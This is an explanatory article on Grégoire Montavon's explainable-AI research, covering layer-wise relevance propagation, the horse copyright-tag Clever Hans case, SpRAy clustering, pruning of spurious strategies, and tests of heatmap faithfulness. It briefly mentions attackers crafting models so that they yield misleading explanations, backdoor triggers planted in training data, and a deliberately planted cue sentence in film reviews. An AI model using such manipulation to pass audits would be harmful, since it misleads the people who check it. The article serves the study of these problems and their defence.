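# Grégoire Montavon on what explainable AI is for: validation, trust and scientific insight

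## Montavon's work and what he means by an explanation

Grégoire Montavon is a machine-learning researcher in Berlin. He works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), methods that show what a machine-learning model bases its predictions on. He received a master's degree in Lausanne in 2009 and a doctorate from the Technische Universität Berlin in 2013, according to *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, his profile page at the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). After some years as a guest professor at the Freie Universität Berlin, he became a professor at Charité, the city's university hospital, in April 2025. He leads a group there on explainable machine learning in medicine, and he told BIFOLD that he wants its methods to be "informative and actionable for medical experts". In a 2017 tutorial, he and two co-authors focused on two uses for explanations: checking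 whether a model works for sound reasons, and learning about the world from what the model has found. Later texts also connect the first use to when people can trust a model's predictions.

Montavon wrote most of the texts behind these views with others. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method with which he is most closely associated. He was the third of six authors, and BIFOLD credits the method to a team under Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek. Müller and Samek also co-wrote the texts that deal most fully with what explanations are for. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) is based on a tutorial from a 2017 conference, and the journal put it online that October.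 *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field. Samek and Montavon contributed equally to it, and the Proceedings of the IEEE, an engineering journal, published it in 2021.

### From a prediction to a heatmap

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "boat" and "no boat". It takes in a photograph as a list of pixel values and computes a score, written f(x), for the amount of evidence that the picture shows a boat. A neural network computes this score in layers of small calculations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and, in a very common design, replaces a negative total with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples. VGG-16, one of the image networks in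 the review, takes in more than 50,000 pixels (224 by 224), and reading its weights would give a person very little idea why a particular photograph scored high.

A relevance score measures how much one input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the prediction. Positive scores indicate evidence for the class, and negative scores indicate evidence against it. Colouring every pixel by its score produces a heatmap. In Montavon and colleagues' example, the red areas cover the boats in the picture and most of the background is blank.

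There are several ways to compute such scores, and they measure different things. An older technique, sensitivity analysis, squares the slope of f with respect to each pixel. Montavon and colleagues point out that these squares add up to the squared steepness of the function at that point, not to f(x). The heatmap then shows which pixels would make a handwritten 2 more or less of a 2 if they changed. The researchers want to know what makes it a 2 in the first place, which requires scores that divide up f(x) itself.

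### How LRP shares out a score

LRP starts at the output, where the relevance is simply f(x), and works backwards to the pixels. At each neuron k, the basic rule of Bach and colleagues divides the neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron i, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron k, and the sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets back from them. The process then repeats one layer down.

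Suppose a single output neuron has two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights 3 and 1. The first input contributes 1 × 3 = 3 and the second contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so the output is 5. The relevance to share out is therefore also 5, and the rule assigns 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. The first input gets more relevance, despite being smaller, because its weight is larger. If the neuron were in the middle of a network and had a relevance of 10, the split would be 6 and 4.

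The shares that each neuron passes on add up to the relevance it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to f(x). Samek and colleagues compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. For the rules in the review, conservation holds exactly only when neurons have no bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the input. With a bias of 1, the neuron above would output 6. The inputs would still get 3 and 2, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias.

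Because conservation makes the scores shares of one total, a researcher can add them up over a region to work out how much of the "boat" score came from the boat and how much from the water around it.

But conservation does not settle what the right shares are. Bach and colleagues are open about this: they define LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy, and they warn that a rule may conserve relevance and still give an answer that makes no sense. To see how much room that leaves, change the second weight in the example from 1 to −1. The contributions are now 3 and −2, and the output is 1. Here are four ways to share out that 1:

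| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −2 |
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and negative treated separately (α = 2, β = 1) | 2 | −1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All four conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues offer the last one as a bad example because it gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction, so it cannot show evidence against it. The basic rule can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would be split into 30 and −29.

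The two middle rows belong to a family of rules in the tutorial. In these rules, α sets how much positive relevance a neuron passes down, β sets how much negative relevance it passes down, and α is always one more than β. On handwritten digits with α = 2, negative relevance was 5% of the total and appeared in sensible places, such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, the share rose to 30% and the negative patches looked random. For GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, α = 1 was more stable. A heatmap therefore depends on the rule as well as the model. Montavon and colleagues suggest starting with α = 1, moving to α = 2 if the heatmaps are too diffuse, and using a numerical test of quality if they are still unsatisfactory.

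### What counts as an explanation

The tutorial defines an interpretation as "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a class the network predicts, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and texts qualify because people can look at them or read them, while a list of unlabelled coordinates does not. One way to interpret "boat" is to search for the image that the network scores highest as a boat and show it as a prototype. In the simplest version, the prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and don't look much like photographs.

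An explanation concerns one decision. Montavon and colleagues define it as "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed, for a given example, to that decision, and relevance scores can be attached to the features. This is a good deal narrower than the everyday word. A heatmap contains no "because", and it doesn't show whether two features mattered separately or only in combination. (Montavon's group at Charité plans to work on explanations built from interactions between features, and from more abstract concepts.)

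The definition also assumes that the reader understands the features. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. It predicted low strength for one sample. According to the explanation, the sample's low cement content and young age lowered the prediction, and its high blast furnace slag content partly offset them. Anyone can follow the part about cement, but the part about slag may mean something only to an engineer.

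The method is meant to work post hoc, which means analysing a model that someone has already trained, without redesigning it. The alternative is to build models that are simple enough to read directly, such as ones that add up a separate term for each input. Samek and colleagues accept that such models are useful for many tasks. They are less help in explaining an existing network, because the simple model would have to copy the complicated one for every possible input. Scientists had also long accepted less accurate predictions from linear models because they could read them, and the post-hoc approach is supposed to remove that trade-off. Montavon similarly described a 2024 seminar, Freie Universität Berlin's *Explainable AI for Data Science*, as being about transparency for models "without sacrificing their predictive accuracy". However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model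 and can be wrong about it.

The second choice Montavon and colleagues make is to seek a functional understanding, meaning knowledge of how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. They contrast this with a "mechanistic or algorithmic understanding", which would describe the network's inner workings and internal representations. A heatmap can show that the pixels of a hull counted towards "boat", but not whether the network contains anything like a hull detector, or where. LRP does pass through every layer, and the tutorial mentions that one can keep only the flow through chosen neurons, but the result is still a description of the input. The tutorial set aside the goal of describing the internal features and computations, which is now called mechanistic interpretability.

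### Two purposes and one heatmap

In 2017, Montavon and colleagues mentioned several possible applications, including data filtering and legal compliance, but discussed only two: validating a model and analysing scientific data.

Developers usually validate a model by measuring its errors on examples kept out of training. Those examples may differ from the data the model will be used on later, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that it will work well in use. In the abstract of another 2017 tutorial, which the French computer-science institute Inria hosts, Montavon warned that in fields where data are scarce, such as medicine and forensics, a model may pick up features that fail on new data "even after careful cross-validation". Cross-validation means repeatedly testing a model on held-back parts of the data set. He proposes using human intuition and knowledge of the field, which requires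 that people can see what the model has learned.

In one of the tutorial's examples, two programs that sort newsgroup posts by topic had similar error rates, but LRP showed that one relied on a small number of keywords and the other on regularities in word counts. The other example is a classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag. In both cases, the developers could not have learned what the program relied on from its error rate alone.

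For the second purpose, the tutorial collects studies that used a network to find something out. In one, researchers trained a network on brain recordings to tell whether a person was imagining moving their right hand or their foot. They used LRP to trace each decision back to electrodes on the skull, and added up the relevance over time to map the brain regions involved. In another, a network predicted where proteins bind to DNA, and researchers tested how mutating each letter of the sequence changed the prediction. This study did not use LRP, so the second purpose doesn't depend on that one method.

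The introduction to the later review keeps both purposes and makes the first more urgent. Samek and colleagues use the example of medical diagnosis, where tissue images contain artefacts from poor image quality or careless labelling. A model trained on little data may rely on these artefacts, and an explanation could reveal this before the model harms a patient. In science, they hope that a model may have learned something from the data that even the scientist doesn't know. They also list things people want from a model besides accuracy, including meeting legal requirements and complementing human expertise in decisions. They later connect trust to validation with the example of a doctor who sees the prediction "healthy" and may want to check that it rests on relevant clinical information before going ahead.

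The tutorial ends by calling transparency a "convergent approach" to both purposes, which makes sense for heatmaps because the calculation is identical. In his slides for the talk *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI*, Montavon (2025) distinguishes the two purposes by their object of interest, which is the model in an audit and the natural system in a scientific study. Suppose that a network predicts how a cancer will develop, and the heatmap is red over the tissue around the tumour instead of the tumour itself. A pathologist might conclude that the network has picked up a quirk of how one hospital stains its slides, but the heatmap would look the same if the surrounding tissue carried information about the disease that nobody had noticed.

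How to search for a prototype depends on its purpose. Montavon and colleagues note that when the aim is to find faults, the search must not be tied too closely to realistic images, since that could hide the strange inputs to which the network responds. When the aim is to learn about the class, the search should stay as close to real data as possible.

To spot a model's fault from a heatmap, the reader needs a fairly good idea of what a sound reason would look like, and everybody has one for horses. The scientific use is aimed at problems where, according to the tutorial, human intuition and domain knowledge are often limited, so the reader has much less to check a heatmap against. Montavon and colleagues suggest tuning the explanation method on a related task that people do understand, and they try this by carrying settings over from handwritten digits to handwritten letters. This helps with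 choosing a rule, but the pathologist would still need other evidence, such as slides from a different hospital, to find out whether the red tissue is a discovery or a staining quirk.

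## The horse photographs: finding flawed strategies and deciding what to trust

The classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag first appeared in *Analyzing Classifiers* by Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), a follow-up to the LRP paper by five of its six authors.

### A tag in the corner

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. It covers 20 object classes, including boats, sheep and horses. Bach and colleagues used it to compare two models. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of edges and texture across the image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adapted to PASCAL.

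The network and the Fisher vector classifier were compared by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. The network scored far higher on sheep, 74% against 50%, but only slightly higher on horses, 81.6% against 80.5%.

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner of the picture. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a small copyright tag. When they averaged the classifier's heatmaps over many horse pictures, the same corner was bright, so the result was not specific to the first picture.

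Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, including Montavon, returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They found such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs and traced them to one online collection of horse-themed pictures. By their account, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. They called the classifier's behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A model with such a strategy gets right answers by using a feature that just happens to accompany them in the data.

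They then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they don't depend on LRP being correct. The researchers edited only a few pictures, but they also split the horse photographs in the test set by whether they had a tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, and the tag made little difference to the network.

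The test score didn't reveal this because the tags were in about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training set and the test set. On such data, the rule "if there is a tag, say horse" works very well. It fails only when a tag appears on a picture of something else or when the tags disappear from the horse pictures. The test set had no such cases, and holding back more pictures from the same collection wouldn't have helped.

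The tag can't fully explain how the classifier recognised horses, since four-fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding tournaments, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles. For boats, it relied on the water. When shown a shipwreck on dry land, it counted strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat".

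Bach and colleagues measured this dependence on surroundings by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the object's hand-drawn bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, and it relied on context particularly heavily for boats and aeroplanes. Calculating the ratio requires annotated boxes, and it doesn't show whether the use of context is harmful.

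### Sorting all the heatmaps at once

Someone still had to look at the right heatmap to notice the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which lets a person check a whole data set by looking at a few groups of heatmaps. It takes one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
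3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and find clusters among the linked heatmaps.
4. Pick out classes with clearly separate clusters and show those clusters to a person.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The researchers compute the eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers, of

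$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose that six heatmaps form two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Strictly speaking there is now only one group, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 indicates that it is really two groups with a weak connection. SpRAy looks for jumps like this one. (The study itself used a rescaled version of L, so that it could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.)

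SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to identify horse pictures: detecting a horse with its rider, a tag in a portrait-format picture, a tag in a landscape-format picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one group, probably because a tag covers very few pixels of a photograph but can account for most of the relevance in a heatmap.

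When the researchers ranked all 20 classes by how clearly their heatmaps separated, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier. This is encouraging, but they already knew about the tag. SpRAy passed a better test by finding something new in the neural network, the model that had done so well in the 2015 comparison.

The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded photographs by repeating the pixels along the border. For a plane in a clear sky, this adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane pictures in which much of the relevance lay on those strips. Making the pictures square in other ways, such as cropping them or filling the strips with noise, lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" each time. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

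A person has to decide whether a strategy found by SpRAy is flawed, and the answer depends on what the model is for. The same study includes a network that played a pinball video game at above-human level by nudging the table and ignoring the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this is rational if all you want is a high score, but a real pinball machine would soon end the game. Similarly, the hurdles are fairly good evidence of a horse at a riding tournament but don't help a model recognize one in a field.

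### Faults in models trained without labels

Both PASCAL classifiers learned from labelled pictures. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else has trained, usually without labels made for any particular task. The foundation model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train a small classifier on these representations.

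In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues looked for Clever Hans strategies in unsupervised models. Montavon is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

These models don't output a class such as "horse", so the researchers explained the similarity between a model's representations of two pictures. They measured it by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. BiLRP, a variant of LRP, runs LRP on each number in both representations and multiplies the resulting heatmaps together to show which pairs of regions made the representations similar.

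They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of OpenAI's image model CLIP, and found that it could represent two chest X-rays as similar largely because both had text annotations. They then trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and results for several other models.

| Model and task | Usual test images | Harder images | Harder images after repair |
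|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 88.6% | 75.2% (one source only) | not reported |
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% (with logos) | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% (with people) | not reported |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% (with people) | not reported |
| D2Neighbors, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.80 (smoother resizing) | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.85 (smoother resizing) | 0.96 |

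SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give altered copies of the same picture similar representations. For comparison, a network of the same design trained on labels lost only 0.6 points on the trucks with logos and 2 points on the fish pictures with people.

The last two rows are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything else. Their results are F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Both detectors relied heavily on fine pixel-level detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths this detail away, D2Neighbors missed 26% of the defective items. It rated the cleaner images as more normal whether or not they showed a defect. Blurring every input from the start largely solved the problem. To repair CLIP, the researchers pruned the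 features that it had over-amplified.

In the COVID-19 data, all the X-rays of infected patients came from one collection on GitHub, while most of the others came from the US National Institutes of Health. The false-alarm rate was 14% over all 70 negative test images and 40% over the 25 that came from GitHub. Both rates amount to about ten images, so practically every false alarm was a GitHub image. This is consistent with the classifier having partly learned to recognise the collection. But the labelled training data had the same imbalance, and the preprint gives no result for a label-trained network on this task, so it is hard to say how much of the fault came from PubMedCLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues warn of "widespread misdiagnosis", but 25 images are limited evidence for such a broad warning.

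The argument that such faults spread is more convincing. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images, and it inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. Anyone who builds on PubMedCLIP may inherit it too. They could correct their own classifier, but the next developer would have to do the same, and retraining the shared model is expensive. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore want to repair the shared model itself. Montavon told BIFOLD that researchers need to re-examine unsupervised learning itself, so that shared models don't pass their flaws on to the systems built on them. The preprint traces the faults more to how the models learn than to the data, in which case cleaning the data wouldn't be enough.

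Kauffmann and colleagues write that their preprint shows "for the first time" that these effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. This is true of representations, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found Clever Hans behaviour in every anomaly detector it examined. All the evidence in the preprint comes from image models. They expect their analysis to extend to language models, but they did not try it.

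### Pruning what nobody has inspected

A developer who downloads a model often has no access to its training data, and so may have no picture that would reveal a fault. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) study this situation in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. For example, the horse classifier's new owner might test it only on pictures without copyright tags, see that every prediction is right and every heatmap highlights the horse, and approve the model. The model could then classify a cat as a horse because the picture has a copyright tag.

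Their solution is to weaken whatever the model did not use on the pictures that the owner approved. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the output of each neuron i by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the average of the neuron's squared output over the approved pictures and λ sets how severe the pruning is. With λ = 1, a neuron that responds to horses and has an average of 9 keeps 90% of its output. A neuron that responds only to tags has an average of 0, and the method silences it. Real networks rarely keep horses and tags in separate neurons, so a second version applies the same rule to combinations of neurons that tend to be active together.

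Linhardt and colleagues tested this version on film reviews. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training data, and a language model learned to treat it as a sign of praise. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning with 2,000 clean reviews raised it to 88.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%.

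This is a big gain in exchange for 2.3 points, but the researchers planted the fault themselves, and it was a particularly strong one. The model had split "unrefined" into pieces, including "fine". When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the model never picked up the false cue.

Results on pictures were more mixed. For skin lesions, where coloured patches in some photographs were the false cue, pruning raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than 10 points but did not remove the effect completely. Retraining the model on clean pictures hardly helped, so a model can keep relying on a cue that is absent from its new training data. In a task with mountain bikes, where the false cue was a grey frame, no method tested, including pruning, improved on the original model. In a model that detects blond hair, pruning helped with people in neckties but made results worse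 for people in hats, probably because the model had been using weaker clues when the hair was hard to see.

The owner also has to choose how much to prune without knowing whether there is a fault. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1 to 5% in accuracy on clean data. The owner can measure that loss but not how much protection pruning gives.

### Can an explanation certify a model?

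Montavon discussed these limits in *XAI and trust*, a talk for the AI for Good programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency. A video listing for the programme's *Trustworthy AI* series gives the date as 26 May 2021, though that is probably when the video went online. According to the organiser's summary, Montavon went through the horse example and SpRAy, then named four challenges.

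The first was fidelity, or faithfulness, meaning that an explanation has to capture the model's strategy accurately. How to evaluate this was still an open question. One common test is to disturb the most relevant pixels and see how quickly the score falls. In the horse case, cutting out the tag served as this test.

Montavon's next concern was understandability. People may be unable to tell whether a complicated strategy is sound, even when the explanation is correct. Relying on a copyright tag is about the easiest strategy to judge. When asked whether some functions are hard to explain, Montavon replied that some perform better than people do, and that people may not understand a correct explanation of them.

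Montavon said that hidden Clever Hans strategies could in theory remain even after SpRAy. SpRAy can only cluster the heatmaps it is given, so it can't reveal a reliance on tags to the owner who has no tagged pictures. Later work on pruning addresses this problem.

The last challenge was manipulation. An attacker can craft inputs or models that produce wrong explanations, which matters most when the people who supply a model want it to pass. Someone in the audience asked about backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. Montavon thought explanations could definitely help find them but might miss some.

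Montavon was also asked whether explanations could help certify a model. He said that auditing was not his field of expertise, but answered that an explanation could be part of the process, though it cannot certify a model on its own. The horse classifier supports this answer. Finding the tag and cutting it out showed that the classifier was flawed, but no number of good heatmaps could have shown that it was sound, because the next picture might contain something new. An auditor can use explanations to reject a model or to decide which further tests to run. To approve a model, the auditor would also need data from other sources and some control over where people use it. In 2021, Montavon thought that only simple models could so far be fully trustworthy for high-stakes autonomous decisions.

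The evidence from the horse pictures, X-rays and film reviews concerns whether models deserve trust, which is a separate matter from whether people trust them. Researchers found faults, confirmed some of them by changing the inputs, and repaired several, but none of these studies measured whether explanations lead doctors or factory inspectors to trust good models more and bad ones less. Linhardt and colleagues' scenario suggests how explanations could increase trust in a bad model. The owner looks at every heatmap, finds nothing wrong, and becomes more confident in a model that will classify a cat as a horse.

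## Tests on images and heart signals: faithfulness and understandability

A heatmap that looks right can still mislead people. Suppose an explanation method marks the largest object in every picture. For the horse classifier, it would colour the horse red and leave the corner blank, and nobody would notice the copyright tag. This heatmap is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects a good reason to look like, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't show what the model relied on.

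Samek, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, illustrate the problem with three heatmaps of a handwritten 3. One is random. Another marks the whole digit, which looks sensible but doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9. The third marks the middle bar and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. They note that the third fits human intuition very well, but they didn't want to rely on intuition to judge heatmaps, so they developed a numerical test.

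### Removing the pixels that matter

The test, called pixel-flipping, removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks as most relevant, one after another, and records the model's score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

For example, take an invented model that adds 4 points for a tag, 1 for a horse and 0.5 for grass. One heatmap ranks the tag first, and a more plausible one ranks the horse first:

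| Parts removed | Score, tag first | Score, horse first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The ranking with the lower sum is more faithful. For real pictures, researchers plot the scores as a curve, measure the area under it and average that area over many pictures. The 2015 study did this for three large photograph collections, and LRP did better than sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards through the network. Several of LRP's inventors ran this comparison. The test checks only the order of the pixels, so a heatmap that gave the tag 40% of the relevance would do as well as one that gave it 90%, as long as the tag came first.

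In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP on two image networks, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the score drops. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a nearly empty input to the real picture and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. The researchers filled in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, which guesses them from their surroundings.

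All three methods did much better than removing pixels at random. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell fastest at first and then levelled off. After the researchers removed 10% of the pixels from a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the network had lost most of its evidence for the dog, but the picture looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern it used. With occlusion and LRP, the score fell steadily until the evidence was gone. LRP worked better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, whose structure suits it less.

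The review uses the heatmaps' average JPEG file size as a stand-in for how easy they are to understand, because a heatmap containing less information should be easier to take in.

| Method | File size in bytes (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) | Explanations per second (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 698 / 694 | 2.4 / 4.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5,795 / 5,978 | 5.8 / 8.7 |
| LRP | 1,828 / 2,928 | 204.1 / 188.7 |

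Occlusion gives the simplest heatmaps, but they only show roughly where the evidence is. Integrated Gradients puts information in every pixel, which the review calls overwhelming. LRP's heatmaps are between these two in detail, and it is fast enough to explain every image in a large data set.

File size is a crude measure, since a blank heatmap would have the smallest file. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to measure how much an explanation helps people with a task, but they consider such tests hard to set up.

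### Does Montavon put faithfulness above plausibility?

The review does not rank either faithfulness or human interpretability above the other, even though much effort has gone into pixel-flipping, which tests faithfulness. It treats them as separate requirements and calls interpretability the "other key requirement" of an explanation.

Interpretability here means understandability, which is different from plausibility. A heatmap with one bright spot on the copyright tag is very easy to understand but isn't what anyone expects from a horse classifier. Montavon and his co-authors want explanations to be both faithful and understandable. An explanation that looks implausible may be the most useful, because it may reveal a fault in the classifier.

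Faithfulness and understandability are hard to separate in practice. The review gives the example of a network that estimates people's age group from photographs. The first LRP heatmaps were full of small red and blue specks, so the researchers switched to a preset that uses different rules in different layers. They preferred the new heatmaps because these were easier to interpret, but that doesn't show that the new heatmaps were more faithful.

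The new heatmaps suggested that the network counted a broad smile as evidence against being 60 or older, so the researchers added a training stage with about 260,000 photographs of celebrities. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.0%. The network no longer counted smiles as evidence against the oldest group, but it now seemed to treat glasses as a sign of age in men. The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the heatmaps were right about smiles, since so many extra photographs of faces would probably have raised accuracy anyway.

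### Two objections to the tests

The result of pixel-flipping depends on what replaces the removed pixels, because the network also reacts to the replacement, such as a black square or a blurred patch. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their 2017 tutorial and advised keeping the altered picture as close as possible to real data.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 attribution methods (methods that give each input feature a relevance score) on more than 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed a lot depending on what replaced the removed features. They also proved that the best method can change even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If feature A has weight 1 and value 5, and feature B has weight 3 and value 1, setting A to zero lowers the score by 5, while setting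 B to zero lowers it by 3. But adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the score three times as much for B as for A.

The advice to stay close to real data has limits, because Picard and colleagues found that replacements that kept pictures realistic left information behind, while those that removed information well produced unrealistic pictures. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, including those in the 2021 review, which used one kind of replacement. This objection applies less to the experiment with the copyright tag. Most horse photographs in the collection never had a tag, so a picture without one was not unusual for the classifier.

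The other objection is that a heatmap may have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures. They suggested that the network's architecture shapes its lower layers so strongly that even untrained layers pick out similar features.

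Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for making many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues list several kinds of methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, and recommend running every method on a randomised copy of the network as a control.

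Montavon is a co-author of a detailed reply to the earlier version of this objection. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. What they reject is ranking methods by how much the explanations change when someone randomises the network from the top layer down. They have two main reasons:

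- **Noise gets excellent scores.** A method that produced random speckle would give a completely different heatmap each time, so it would look very sensitive to the weights while explaining nothing.
- **Some things should stay the same.** If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, then no upper layers, trained or random, can use it. A faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases.

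They demonstrated the second point on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12. The LRP heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and mostly ignored water and grass. This is partly because strongly active neurons tend to dominate what comes after them. By the paper's theorem, if the neurons in one group are at least ten times as active as those in another group of the same size, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the less active group contribute more.

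These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they are less convincing as a defence of heatmaps in general. The argument about the lake depends on the lower layers being trained, so it doesn't explain why a completely random network should give a plausible heatmap. Binder and colleagues also support their case by showing that LRP did better than several gradient-based methods when they replaced relevant patches with blurred ones. This is a form of pixel-flipping, and they concede that other replacements would give different results.

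Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two researchers at Google, also replied to the 2018 finding. They kept the plus and minus signs of the scores and left out pixels whose scores Integrated Gradients sets to zero by design. The scores for random and trained networks were then uncorrelated. This answers the numerical part of the objection to Integrated Gradients, but people looking at a heatmap may still not see the difference.

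Méloux and colleagues consider it a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Samek and colleagues made a related point in 2021, that a right strategy and a wrong one can produce the same explanation. Neither pixel-flipping nor comparison with a randomised copy can distinguish the two strategies in that case. That requires an experiment in which they would lead to different predictions, such as pasting the copyright tag onto a sports car.

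### Explaining predictions with named patterns

A faithful heatmap is of little use if nobody can interpret the features. The 2021 review includes a network that classifies speakers as male or female from the raw sound wave. Its heatmaps showed relevance along the outer edge of the wave, which means little to a person. The researchers converted the recordings to spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and trained a new network on them. Its heatmaps highlighted low frequencies and their overtones, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 95.9%. However, the new heatmaps explain the new network, not the original one.

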